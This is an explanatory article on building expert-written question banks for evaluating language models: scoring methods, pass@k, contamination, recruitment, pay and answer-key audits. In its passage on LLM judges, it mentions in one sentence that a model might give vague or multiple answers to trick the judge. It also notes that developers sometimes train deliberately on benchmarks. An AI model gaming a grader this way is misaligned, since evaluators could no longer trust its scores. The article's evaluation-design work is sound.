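# Expert-written question banks for evaluating language models: how they are commissioned, graded by difficulty, sorted by type and checked

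## What is an expert-written question bank?

An expert-written question bank is a collection of questions that specialists in a field write to measure what a language model (a program that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) knows and can work out. Each question comes with an answer that the bank's makers consider correct. Researchers give the questions to a model, compare its answers with the stored ones and report a score. They usually call the collection a benchmark.

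Expert-written question banks tend to be small because specialists' time is expensive. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 448 questions for GPQA, a graduate-level science bank, and 300 for FrontierMath, a bank of advanced mathematics. MMLU, a general-knowledge bank whose makers gathered its questions from existing material, has 15,908.

### One item and its fields

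*NuclearQA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank of 100 questions, one of which is "How many neutrons are inside a U-238 atom?" The 238 is the total number of protons and neutrons. Uranium has 92 protons, so the answer is 238 − 92 = 146. An item is a question together with its reference answer and labels. A full record of this item could look as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
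| Question | How many neutrons are inside a U-238 atom? |
| Answer key | 146 |
| Worked solution | Mass number 238 minus atomic number 92 |
| Sub-discipline | Nuclear physics: atomic structure |
| Difficulty level | Simple |
| Question type | Calculation |
| Author | Name or code of the specialist who wrote it |

The record is a composite with illustrative labels, and the fields vary from bank to bank. NuclearQA, for example, labels each item by difficulty, by whether the answer is short or open, by whether the answer has one part or several, and by the kind of answer, which for this item is "numerical".

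Scoring a model requires only the question and the answer key (the answer that counts as correct). The worked solution mostly helps the people who build the bank. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level mathematics questions whose contributors had to enter a solution and references after the answer. The solutions were not used in scoring, but in several cases writing one down exposed a mistake and changed the answer. The organisers can use the author field to see whom to ask when somebody doubts a key. Readers can use the remaining labels to split a score and see whether a model that does well overall fails on, say, hard calculations in one sub-discipline.

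Question labels are easy to get wrong, since a wrong label does not affect the total score. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) prints one stored item in full, a question about atomic force microscopes, which scan a surface with a fine tip. The record holds an identifier, the question, four options marked 1 or 0, a list of keywords and the name of the scoring rule. Its description field reads "Reasoning-based", but its keywords include the tag for knowledge questions.

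### Answer formats and scoring

In a multiple-choice item, the model receives a question and a list of options, one of them correct. The author writes the wrong options, called distractors, to look plausible. If the question asks how many neutrons a U-238 atom has, the distractors might be 92, 143 and 238. Scoring is easy because a program only has to compare the chosen option with the key. The drawback is that a model can be right by chance, since random guessing gets an average of 25% of four-option items and 10% of ten-option items right.

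The options can also contain clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a successor with ten options, where chance is 10%. A language model wrote the additional distractors in MMLU-Pro, and the researchers suspect that this practice makes the problem worse. However, their small model was trained on options from the same banks, and without that training it got 23% on MMLU-Pro. The experiment therefore measures how much information the options hold, and an ordinary test-taker may not use all of it. A second result bears more directly on published scores. Accuracy across models on questions from GPQA Diamond, a selected part of GPQA, fell by over 20 percentage points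 when the researchers removed the options.

A short exact answer is a number, a name or a formula that the model has to produce unaided, which removes most of the guessing. Stump and colleagues told contributors that answers must be "unguessable", meaning that a reader who made several guesses without working out the problem should have no realistic chance of being right. Contributors sometimes struggled with this rule, and several of their questions turned out to have only a handful of possible answers.

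The simplest way to score a short answer is exact match, in which a program compares the characters of the answer with those of the key. If the key is "146", the answer "146 neutrons" fails unless somebody has written a rule to strip the unit. Partial credit for overlapping characters does not help because, as Acharya and colleagues point out, "H" would count as half right for the symbol of helium, even though it is the symbol of hydrogen. Numerical tolerance has to suit the item. An answer of 7.99 for the atomic number of oxygen is wrong, since no atom has a fractional number of protons, but a deviation of that size might be harmless in a measured quantity.

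Comparing characters is not enough to grade formulas, because $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$ are the same answer. Algebra software can check by rule whether two formulas are equivalent. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026) used such software for MathArena, their platform for testing models on mathematics, and found that it needed more and more manual fixes as the problems got harder. In August 2026 they replaced it with an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the key. On the earlier editions of their question set, the judge agreed with the established verdict for 99.65% of responses.

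An LLM judge is reliable mainly when it has the answer key. Chandak and colleagues measured how well LLM judges agreed with rule-based grading on a set of competition mathematics problems, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 0.72 without the key and 0.98 with it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the key. Testing models this way cost no more than multiple choice, because the tested models wrote longer responses when they were given options. Chandak and colleagues did not test what happens when a model gives vague or multiple answers to trick the judge, and a commercially important bank would need that test.

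Open answers run to a sentence or more, and several different answers may be acceptable, as with NuclearQA's question about why some reactor designs include poison rods. Guessing rarely succeeds, but a specialist has to do the grading. For NuclearQA, a specialist rated every response from 1 (outside the field or nonsensical) through 3 (incorrect but related) to 5 (correct). Such a scale records more than right and wrong, but its average can mislead. Flan-T5, one of the four models tested, averaged 3.09 with 13 correct answers, while Llama 2 averaged 2.90 with 27. Half of Flan-T5's answers were wrong but on topic. Acharya and colleagues therefore ranked the models by number of correct answers.

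Human graders employed by Chandak and colleagues spent more than a minute on each response, even with a reference answer to compare against. At one minute per response, grading ten models that each attempt a thousand items four times would take about 670 hours.

### Four sources of questions

Specialists who write new questions are one source among four. The others are exams that people already sit, course material, and language models.

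Existing exams are the cheapest source of questions because examiners have already written and checked them. A model's score can also be compared with those of human candidates. Ni and colleagues list several banks of this kind, including GAOKAO-Bench, which has 2,811 questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. However, the questions are not original, and past papers circulate online with their solutions. Dekoninck and colleagues used to test models on recent mathematics competitions but have retired all of those sets because models had become too good at them and the problems might have entered training data.

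Course material is similar. SciBench, for example, takes college-level science problems from textbooks. Textbook problems often come with worked solutions, and the chapters already sort them by topic. But the book may well be in a model's training data. When Ríos-García and colleagues built their own bank, the reviewers rejected any item that was easy to find online or in a standard textbook.

Questions written by language models have improved most. In 2023 Acharya and colleagues turned to specialists because the automatic generators they looked at were not good enough. By 2026 MathArena was producing a monthly edition from newly published mathematics papers for about $100 in model fees and one day of human review. A model discards some 95% of the papers based on their abstracts, then extracts a question and answer from each of the rest. A further pass checks that each question is complete,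 has a unique answer and does not give that answer away, and a person reviews what is left. The August edition had 57 questions. By comparison, 49 unpaid mathematicians took about six weeks to bring the Leipzig collection to 100 questions.

Generated questions have a high error rate before review. For *GenLimitLib* (2026), a project in formal mathematics, leading models drafted 1,401 multiple-choice questions, and an audit rejected 206 as incorrect and two as unverifiable, about one in seven. Specialists' answer keys contain errors too. Generated questions may also be biased, since a model may favour questions that suit models. However, Dekoninck and colleagues compared 28 models on their generated questions and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which human experts wrote, and found a correlation of 0.95. This suggests that the two sets rank models similarly, but it is weaker evidence about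 individual questions, because a group that mixes strong and weak models will produce a high correlation on almost any two reasonable mathematics tests. MathArena's questions are also only partly original, since they ask for results that mathematicians had just proved.

Specialists can write questions that did not exist before, even in fields that may lack a steady supply of new papers with clear answers. But specialists are slow and expensive, and their questions are no longer new once somebody publishes them.

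### Contamination

A bank is contaminated when its items or answers appear in a model's training data. Ni and colleagues compare testing a model on such a bank to an "open-book exam". *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways contamination happens: web crawlers copy the bank's own files; blog posts and teaching materials repeat the questions; question-and-answer sets for later stages of training include similar items; and some developers deliberately train on a bank to raise their score. Paraphrases and translations also count, so a search for the exact wording will miss some contamination.

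A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three cases: search results that reveal only which bank a question belongs to, pages that contain the source passage, and pages that contain the question with its answer. To prevent this, MathArena tests models without an internet connection.

Many makers add a canary string to their files, a unique run of characters that lets developers recognise the bank and leave it out of training. The practice goes back to BIG-bench, a large collaborative bank, and works only if developers do the filtering. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce such strings, so some marked text evidently got into their training data. This does not show that the models learned any answers, because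 blog posts about evaluation carry the same string and the models may have learned it from those.

A private test set, which the makers never publish, gives stronger protection. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, also attaches its public canary string to every unpublished item. If a model reproduces the string although its developer never had the public files, the private items have probably leaked. But outsiders rarely know what a developer's crawlers have collected, so they can seldom be sure that the string came from the private items. Keeping the test set private also prevents outsiders from checking the answer keys.

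Stump and colleagues published their questions without the answers. They still expect later models to score higher for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, because the papers behind many of the questions will enter training data. To address this problem, MathArena replaces each edition of its final-answer questions after three months.

### Accuracy, mean@k and pass@k

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. A score based on one attempt at each question depends partly on luck, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently the next time. Researchers therefore often ask each question several times.

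| Item | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Share correct | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | 4/4 | yes |
| B | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 1/4 | yes |
| C | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0/4 | no |

Mean@4 is the average accuracy over the four attempts, which here is 5 correct answers out of 12, or 42%. Pass@4 is the share of items the model solved at least once in the four attempts, which is 2 out of 3, or 67%. Running only the first attempt would have given a score of 33%.

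Researchers can also estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts. If a model makes $n$ attempts at an item and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate, which *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) credits to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all items. The fraction is the proportion of possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain only wrong answers. For item B and $k=2$, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 1/2. With $k=1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, which is why *N-GRPO* (2026), a paper on model training, uses its mean over 32 attempts as an estimate of pass@1.

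Pass@k is a poor metric for multiple-choice questions because a model can score well by guessing. If it guesses independently at random among four options, the probability that it picks the right one at least once in four attempts is $1-(3/4)^4$, or about 68%.

Even on questions that are hard to guess, the share of attempts a model gets right and the number of questions it solves at least once can rank models differently. In May 2026, three models attempted each of the 100 Leipzig questions 20 times. GPT-5.5 led on both measures, with 52% of its attempts correct and 75 questions solved at least once. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 20% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 15%, yet Claude solved 44 questions at least once and Gemini 40. Of Claude's 44 questions, 19 were answered correctly in no more than three of the 20 attempts. On these figures, Gemini is the better choice for someone who will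 ask each question once, because Claude's lead in questions solved helps only if the user can tell which of the 20 answers is right.

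## Who writes the questions, and how are they recruited?

Stump and colleagues did most of the work on their Leipzig collection at a three-day workshop with 35 participants. Other organisers have used their own staff, prize competitions, paid online panels, university students and practising professionals. The choice affects how many questions a bank contains, how hard they are and which subjects they mostly cover.

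### Where the authors come from

The simplest arrangement is a small team inside one organisation. Specialists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, wrote NuclearQA. Acharya and colleagues objected to the poor output of automatic generators, and doubted that questions a model could extract from text would be a fair test of similar models. They also rejected the usual alternative, crowdsourcing, in which members of the public write questions through a website, because the field is so technical. They accepted a much smaller bank as a result.

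Their objection applies to the general public, but researchers can also use crowdsourcing sites to find people with particular qualifications. For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited experts through Prolific, where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They admitted people with a formal education in their field and at least three years' work in it, and asked each for five questions. This produced 2,177 usable questions from 524 experts in 32 fields. The abstract's figure of 484 experts probably includes only those who went on to check models' answers to their own questions. The paper reports that 92% of the question writers did so, which is about 482 people.

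The panel's task was easier than writing an exam because participants wrote down questions they had met at work or were curious about, and they did not need to know the answers. Only 444 of the questions are labeled as having a single unambiguous answer. Many of the rest are requests for advice, opinions or summaries, and someone would have to rewrite them before a program could grade them.

An open call reaches people the organisers don't know. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) invited submissions from anywhere in the world and published 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The contributors were mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, and they came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. The sample questions cover topics that a team recruiting through its own contacts might well have missed, such as hummingbird anatomy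 and the syllables of Biblical Hebrew.

Open calls do not always attract many contributors. In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a bank of 1,141 mathematics questions they built for a South Korean government programme. Of the 86 people whose questions were accepted through the main submission system, the organisers had approached 72 directly, and only 14 had come through the public website. The three most active public contributors submitted 20 questions between them, whereas the five most active invited ones submitted 434. A project without the publicity of Humanity's Last Exam may do better to write to university departments than to rely on an open call. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the organisers also asked mathematicians directly for problems with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. They chose ten for their formal test.

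Practising professionals are harder to reach through universities. For *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the technology company ByteDance found more than 1,000 of them, in fields such as law, medicine, finance and education, through direct registration, personal referrals and outside vendors. Each could submit at most three prompts, which stops a few prolific writers from filling the bank with their own specialities and habits. The cap also means that the organisers had to screen and train at least 449 people to produce the finished bank of 1,346 tasks.

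Students are the easiest group for a university to reach. For *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 178 physics students at Peking University contributed, adapted and refined problems. Reviewers approved 757 problems, and 500 remained after another group of students tried to solve them. The problems range from school exercises to Physics Olympiad level, a range that physics students know from their own training.

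Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Bench*, recruited 51 senior undergraduates and graduate students from 19 departments at Tsinghua University, with at least two from each, to collect questions from exams, textbooks and homework rather than write them. The students collected 10,270 questions, about 200 each, and the researchers kept 1,759. The students used their expertise to select questions that require reasoning rather than just memory. Collecting questions is much faster than writing them, but questions from course material carry a risk of contamination.

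The table summarises what the papers disclose in their accounts of recruitment.

| Bank | Authors | Questions kept | Kept per author | Proof of expertise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuclearQA | Not stated | 100 | Not stated | Specialist staff | Not stated |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Nearly 1,000 | 2,500 | 2.5 | Name and affiliation, then review of each question | Prizes of $5,000 or $500, co-authorship |
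| ExpertQA | 524 | 2,177 | 4.2 | Education and three years' work | $15 an hour plus bonuses |
| Soohak | 105 | 1,141 | 11 | Invitation for the hardest part | $36 to $3,623 per question, co-authorship or both |
| PHYBench | 178 | 500 | 2.8 | Place at a physics school | Name in the paper |
| R-Bench | 51 (collectors) | 1,759 | 34 | Advanced study in the department | Not stated |
| XpertBench | Over 1,000 | 1,346 | About 1.3 | Three years' practice, exam and trial task | Not stated |

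### Checking that an expert is an expert

A requirement such as three years' work is easy to apply, but it does not show that somebody can write a good question. Malaviya and colleagues mention no entrance test. They did check some of the panel's later judgements of models' answers, covering 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, fields they knew themselves. On most of the points they compared, they agreed with the panel more than 85% of the time. This suggests that the participants mostly knew their fields, though judging an answer is a different skill from writing a question.

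ByteDance's screening was stricter. Candidates sat an exam in their field and then wrote a trial task under the same instructions as the real tasks. A senior expert reviewed the trial task. The final group held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. The trial task is probably the most useful of these checks because it tests the job itself. A medical licence shows that a doctor may treat patients, but many good doctors have never had to write a question with one defensible answer.

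Humanity's Last Exam relied mainly on reviewing the questions rather than checking contributors' credentials. Contributors gave their name and affiliation and explained their solution, and reviewers with graduate degrees then judged the submission. This allows talented people without the usual credentials to contribute, but it depends on finding reviewers who know the subject well enough to catch mistakes.

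Screening contributors also doesn't stop a qualified person from submitting a question that a language model wrote. Son and colleagues made contributors sign a statement that they had used no AI, and banned some who tried to submit AI-written questions anyway. They also invited their most prolific students, five people who had submitted 434 questions between them, to the office to confirm that the questions were their own.

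### What each reward encourages

Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A question reached human reviewers only if leading models had failed it, which gave contributors good reason to try many ideas and submit the ones that models got wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 led to a question that went to review. The prize money averages about $7 per attempt. People who enjoy contests may accept those odds, but busy specialists who want to know in advance what they will earn for their time probably won't.

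A prize for questions that models get wrong produces hard questions, but it can also reward bad ones, because a model that answers correctly will appear to fail if the answer key is wrong. The organisers tried to prevent this by having people review the questions and by choosing the prizewinners themselves.

Paying the same fee for every accepted question gives writers a reason to produce easy ones quickly. Son and colleagues avoided this by linking the fee to the part of the bank that a question entered, which depended on how strong the models that failed it were. They also capped each person's earnings at $20,000. The five people who submitted the most questions were all students, and their questions mostly went into the easier part of the bank. None of them was among the five who earned the most, who were mainly faculty members writing for the hardest part and received $68,000 in total.

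Hourly pay gives writers no reason to rush, but it doesn't reward them for writing harder questions either. It suits a bank that needs ordinary questions from many fields. ExpertQA paid $15 an hour, which is unlikely to have attracted many senior lawyers or surgeons, at least from rich countries.

Offering co-authorship costs the organisers almost nothing. It matters most to people who need publications, such as doctoral students and young researchers, and may not matter to an engineer in industry. In Humanity's Last Exam, one accepted question was enough to qualify, so anyone who only wanted authorship could stop after one. Being named should also make contributors more careful, although the effect may be weak when a thousand people are listed.

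Unpaid contributors, like those in Leipzig, tend to be already curious about what models can do, and they have little reason to pad a bank with quickly written questions. But the organisers have less control over coverage, since volunteers write about what interests them, and a subject whose specialists dislike AI may get no questions.

These effects are partly guesswork, because none of the projects randomly assigned contributors to different rewards, and the question banks also differ in subject, date and instructions.

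### Published pay and hours

Few projects report what a question cost or how long it took to write. NuclearQA, PHYBench, R-Bench and XpertBench give neither figure in their accounts of recruitment, and Humanity's Last Exam lists prizes there but not writing time. ExpertQA reports its hourly rate and an average of 13.83 minutes to check one model-written answer, which comes to about $3.50, but doesn't report how long a question took to write.

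Soohak gives the most detailed figures. Contributors said a question for the hardest part often took a day or more. The highest fee, $3,623, would work out to about $450 an hour for a question that took one eight-hour day, or about $90 an hour for one that took a full working week. At the lowest fee, $36, an author would have to finish in under two and a half hours to earn more than ExpertQA's $15 an hour. Authreceived nothing for rejected questions, so their average hourly pay was lower than these figures suggest. Soohak also paid people $340 to take a nominally four-and-a-half-hour test on its questions, or about $75 an hour.

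Contributors to the main system also had to transfer all rights to an accepted problem and could not reuse or publish it. This matters little for a routine exercise, but if a hard question draws on an unpublished idea, a mathematician might prefer to keep the idea for a paper.

The project had about $550,000 in government funding, or about $480 for each question in the finished bank, including recruitment, review and testing. That figure is a useful starting point for a budget, but it comes from one project in one subject, and a bank in chemical engineering or medicine could cost much more or less.

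### Are people who can write hard questions scarce?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the supply of good question writers limits how well anyone can measure advanced models. Their argument starts from the fact that a question separates models only if some get it right and others get it wrong. They express the usefulness of question $j$ as

$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c)(1 - z_j)$$

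Here $\theta_j$ is the difficulty of the question and $c$ is the ability of the best current models. The function $\phi$ is highest when the two are equal and falls as the gap between them grows. The term $z_j$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, either because of contamination or because developers have tuned their models to it.

As models improve, $c$ rises and old questions become too easy, so somebody has to write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang think that very few people can do this. It takes deep knowledge of a field, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with the ways models fail, and skill in designing tests. They call people with all four the "evaluative 1%". Hiring thousands of less expert writers would not help, because their questions would mostly be easy or medium. The cost of a useful question therefore rises faster and faster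 as models improve.

The accelerating cost is an assumption of the paper's model, and the 1% is a label, not a measurement. Its evidence is pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. These people earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks and rarest credentials earned 35 to 50% more. That fits the argument, but the tasks were not specifically question writing, and the paper gives no hourly rates in dollars. Even a 50% premium is rather modest if these experts are as rare as the paper suggests.

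Humanity's Last Exam and XpertBench each found around 1,000 contributors, so the recruitment figures do not suggest a general shortage of experts. Question writers did not always need to be senior, either. The Peking University students finished their physics problems in 2025. The best model tested at the time got only 36.9% of them right, while other students from the same school averaged 61.9%.

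There is better evidence that the hardest questions are getting more expensive to write. One contributor told Son and colleagues that in an earlier project in 2025, writers could sometimes turn a single research paper into a hard question. As models got better at finding and using papers, this worked less well, and a hard question increasingly had to combine ideas from several specialised papers. This is one person's account, but it matches the mechanism that Esposito and Zhang assume. The fees are also consistent with rising costs, since the highest was about 100 times the lowest. However, the organisers set those fees, and harder questions also took longer to write, so hourly pay may have risen much less.

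Hard questions also have to be replaced quickly. By September 2026, about four months after the mathematicians in Leipzig had finished writing, models had solved all but one of their 100 questions.

The scarce resource is time from specialists who can still write questions that the best models fail, and there are probably fewer of them with each new generation of models. Students or a well-screened panel can write most of a bank's simple and medium questions, which leaves more of the budget for specialists to write the hard ones.

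## What are the experts asked to write?

Question-writing projects usually give experts a form to fill in for each question and guidelines on what the organisers will accept. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues required the question, its answer, a detailed explanation of the solution, the academic subject, and the contributor's name and institution. Other projects also ask for references, a difficulty level, a question type or a note on where the idea came from.

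### The question and its answer

A question has to state every assumption that affects the answer. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) describes 500 everyday calculations written by researchers at Omni Calculator, a company that runs online calculators. One question asks what $50,000 will grow to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The answer key gives $53,892.27. If the question left out "compounded weekly", a model that assumed monthly compounding would answer $53,885.81, and the graders would mark it wrong because they accept only the figure that the company's calculator displays. Each question matches one calculator, which guarantees a single answer but limits the question writers to problems that a calculator already solves.

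Research problems need more explanation. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked more than 50 physicists to write problems that specify every symbol, convention and unit. For a numerical answer, the physicist also states how large a deviation is acceptable. If the answer is a formula that could be written in too many ways, the physicist asks for a short computer program instead and chooses the inputs for testing it.

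Physics answers can be easy to guess, because many results take familiar values such as 0, 1/2 or π whatever the details of the system. Zhu and colleagues therefore wanted answers that depend on those details, such as a large integer or a number with several decimal places. The answer to their published sample, a question about detecting errors in a quantum computer, contains a ratio of two polynomials with coefficients such as 253952/50625. Where a yes-or-no question was unavoidable, the expert wrote several related ones, and a model had to get them all right. A model guessing at random would get five such questions right about once in 32 attempts, though a model that used the connections between them could do better.

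Guidelines for multiple-choice items also have to explain how to write distractors. *ELAIPBench* (2025), a bank of 403 questions about AI research papers, prints its instructions in full. Distractors should contain misleading phrasing or partial truths, statements that fit some of the paper but are wrong overall. The options may not use technical terms that the paper leaves undefined, and nobody should be able to find the answer by searching for a keyword. Partial truths make good distractors, but another expert may be able to defend one as correct. The project discouraged this by paying 30 yuan (about $4) per question and reducing the fee if a second person could not reach the answer from the evidence the writer had supplied.

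### Solutions, labels and originality

The physicists who wrote for Zhu and colleagues submitted solutions that were often more detailed than a journal article, with derivations, computer code, supporting data and references. Some also solved the problem a second way, which is probably the best check an author can do alone, because two different methods are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

Some questions have no short answer, so the author must write a marking scheme. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of research tasks that scientists wrote for OpenAI. Each task should take a researcher at least three to five hours. The scientist who wrote the task divides ten points among conditions, such as writing down a particular equation, and a response needs seven points to count as a success. The conditions are meant to be pass-or-fail, but a published sample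 gives half a point for a partly adequate explanation, so the grader still has to use some judgement.

The experts often label their questions by sub-discipline, difficulty and type. They know which sub-discipline a question belongs to because it is their own field. Difficulty and type are harder to label consistently because two people may mean different things by "hard" or "reasoning", so the guidelines need to define these terms.

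Projects differ in what they count as an original question. Phan and colleagues accepted original work, non-trivial combinations of published information, and material from unpublished research. Wang and colleagues let question writers start from an existing problem if they changed it substantially, and asked them to list their sources of inspiration. Such a list is more useful than a signed statement that the question is original, because a reviewer can look up the sources and compare them with the question.

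Zhu and colleagues required each question to be new, with an answer that a web search would not find but that a solver could work out from public knowledge. Question writers mostly did this by changing a published result, applying a known method to a particular system, or working out a step that a paper had skipped.

Because written rules were not enough for this kind of problem, the coordinators also gave each physicist an introduction of at least an hour to language models and the design criteria. A finished problem took more than 40 hours of expert effort on average, which comes to over 2,800 hours for the 71 problems in the bank.

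### The Leipzig project

The Leipzig mathematics collection began in March 2026, when three mathematicians, Veronica Calvo Cortes, Christian Stump and Bernd Sturmfels, decided to invite colleagues to write questions for language models. The 49 contributors wrote their questions between 1 April and 15 May, and 35 of them met for a workshop on 11–13 May at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig. On the workshop's web page, Stump and colleagues promised practice in prompting and benchmark design, and said they wanted participants to learn to use AI in their own research.

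The guidelines that Stump and colleagues gave contributors had four main rules about content:

- The answer must be unique, well defined and unguessable. It can be a number, a polynomial or a formula, for example.
- The answer must not be a proof or a set of necessary or sufficient conditions.
- The difficulty must not come from computation alone. Contributors could use algebra software, but a computation should not be the core of the question.
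- The solution must not use results from work that is not publicly accessible.

The last rule was meant to stop models from failing just because they had never seen the source material. For similar reasons, a question should not trick models into a trivial misunderstanding, such as reading a variable called π as the number 3.14.

One of the shorter questions shows how a numerical answer can meet these rules. It asks how many ways there are to order the numbers 1 to 20 so that exactly 30 pairs are out of order and two particular patterns never appear. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so checking them one by one is impractical, and a solver has to find some structure in the problem. The answer is a single number, which is easy to grade and very hard to guess.

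Contributors submitted questions through a website called ScienceBench, starting with the question and its answer. Two language models checked the entry against the guidelines, and then five models tried to solve the question without seeing the answer. If no more than three succeeded, the contributor could enter a worked solution and references.

Contributors wrote the solution after the models had attempted the question. Writing it exposed some mistakes, but by then a question could already have counted as too hard for the models because its answer key was wrong. Asking for the solution first would be safer, but contributors would then spend time writing solutions to questions that turn out to be too easy.

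Many contributors also changed their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies, even when the question had already passed. They could talk to the same models in a chat window, and 39 of the 49 contributors did, in 483 conversations.

Workshop participants worked in small groups that changed every day. On the first day, the organisers mixed people from different areas of mathematics and with different amounts of experience with AI tools. Each day ended with a look at some of the submissions and a discussion of what people had found difficult. On the last day, participants solved and reviewed one another's questions and compared the models' solutions with the intended ones. The paper does not compare questions written at the workshop with those written elsewhere, so it is unclear how much the workshop improved the questions. But a colleague who tries to solve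 a question is more likely than its author to notice a missing assumption, because the author already knows what the question means.

Some of the rules caused trouble, including the requirement that answers be unguessable. Contributors could sometimes meet it by asking for a quantity with a wider range of possible values, as the physicists did.

The ban on unpublished work was a bigger constraint, since many contributors would have preferred to write about their current research, the material they know best. The rule makes a failure easier to interpret, because a model cannot be expected to know an unpublished theorem. The organisers suggested writing questions that build on existing research but go beyond what fits in a paper, such as a long worked example. Contributors could therefore write new questions about published theory, much like the physics problems, but not questions that need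 a new theorem.

The guidelines did not separately require questions to define their own notation. In one question, the solver must use the notation of a linked paper, although the five models had no web access at that stage. At least one model still answered correctly. The others may have failed because they did not know the notation, which is the kind of failure the organisers wanted to avoid.

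### The Leipzig audit

The organisers started looking for errors while contributors were still writing questions. The contributors could all see every question and the models' answers to it, and the resulting discussions led to corrections, some of them major.

After the workshop, a language model reviewed each submission for typos, inconsistencies, missing content and faulty reasoning. It flagged 16 possible mathematical problems, and the organisers emailed the authors. In response, the authors revised the statements of 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the project removed three others. If these were all different questions, 15 of the 16 warnings led to a change.

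Four more answers turned out to be wrong when stronger models attempted the questions. The authors changed three to the answers GPT-5.5 Pro had given and the fourth to a different one, so the organisers were right to go back to the authors rather than adopt the model's answer. The authors also rechecked the questions that no model had solved.

These four errors had survived both the authors' own write-ups and the earlier review, so it is worth comparing the answer key with a strong model's answer even after a careful review. Agreement is also good evidence that the key is right, at least for an unguessable question, since otherwise the model and the author must have made the same mistake. The comparison is less helpful for questions that models cannot solve, because a disagreement may only mean that the model is wrong.

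### Questions from working life

Mathematicians can be asked for questions with one exact answer, but much professional work does not produce exact answers. For ExpertQA, Malaviya and colleagues asked each participant to write five questions, at least two of which had to describe a hypothetical situation and ask something about it. They asked for challenging technical questions that no single web page would answer completely, and participants labeled each question by type.

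The requirement for scenarios seems to have strongly affected what people wrote. Of the 2,177 questions in the bank, 853 (39%) are labelled as scenarios, close to the two in five that the organisers had asked for. The real share is probably higher, since the participants did not apply the label consistently. For example, one question describes a 48-year-old woman with cancer of the oesophagus and asks about the stage of her disease and possible treatments, but its author labelled it as a question with a single answer and a request for a summary, not as a scenario. Someone should check the labels before anybody uses them to split the scores.

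ByteDance went further in *Xpertbench* and trained its professionals to tell an exam question from a professional task. An exam question might ask a lawyer how long a client has to sue over a broken contract. The corresponding task would supply the contract and the letters between the two sides, and ask for a memo advising the client whether to sue. (Both are illustrations, not items from the bank.)

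For each task, the professional described the work situation, the background material or knowledge needed, and the required output, and then wrote a reference answer. A good memo can take many forms, so a program cannot grade one by comparing it with the reference. A language model therefore drafted a list of checkpoints, which either the original author or another expert rewrote. Most tasks have 15 to 40 checkpoints. Each covers a single requirement that a response either meets or does not, and has a weight from 1 to 10.

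These tasks are much closer to professional work than exam questions are, but each one takes more writing and the weights depend on an expert's opinion. If the goal is only to test whether a model has the facts and can do the calculations, exam questions are cheaper and easier to grade.

### A model questionnaire

The example form below is for questions with a short, exact answer. It is written for an invented field, fog-bell engineering, the design of bells that warn ships in bad weather.

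| Field on the form | Sample entry | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A fog bell on the shore rings every 10 seconds. A hovercraft heads straight for it at 34 m/s through still air, in which sound travels at 340 m/s. How many seconds apart does the pilot hear the rings? | The model sees nothing else, so every value and assumption has to be here. |
| Answer key | 9.09 | Graders need one value to compare with the response. |
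| Unit and tolerance | Seconds; ±0.01 | A correct answer should not fail because of rounding. |
| Worked solution | The sounds of two successive rings are 340 × 10 = 3,400 m apart. The hovercraft and the sound approach each other at 374 m/s, and 3,400 ÷ 374 = 9.09. | Writing it out can expose a mistake, and a reviewer can follow the steps. |
| Likely wrong answers | 10 (ignores the movement); 9.00 (treats the bell as moving instead of the hovercraft) | The author can check that wrong methods give different results. The values can also serve as distractors. |
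| References | A physics textbook chapter on the Doppler effect | The reviewer can confirm that the necessary knowledge is public. |
| Source of the idea | A textbook exercise about sirens | The reviewer can compare the two and judge how much is new. |
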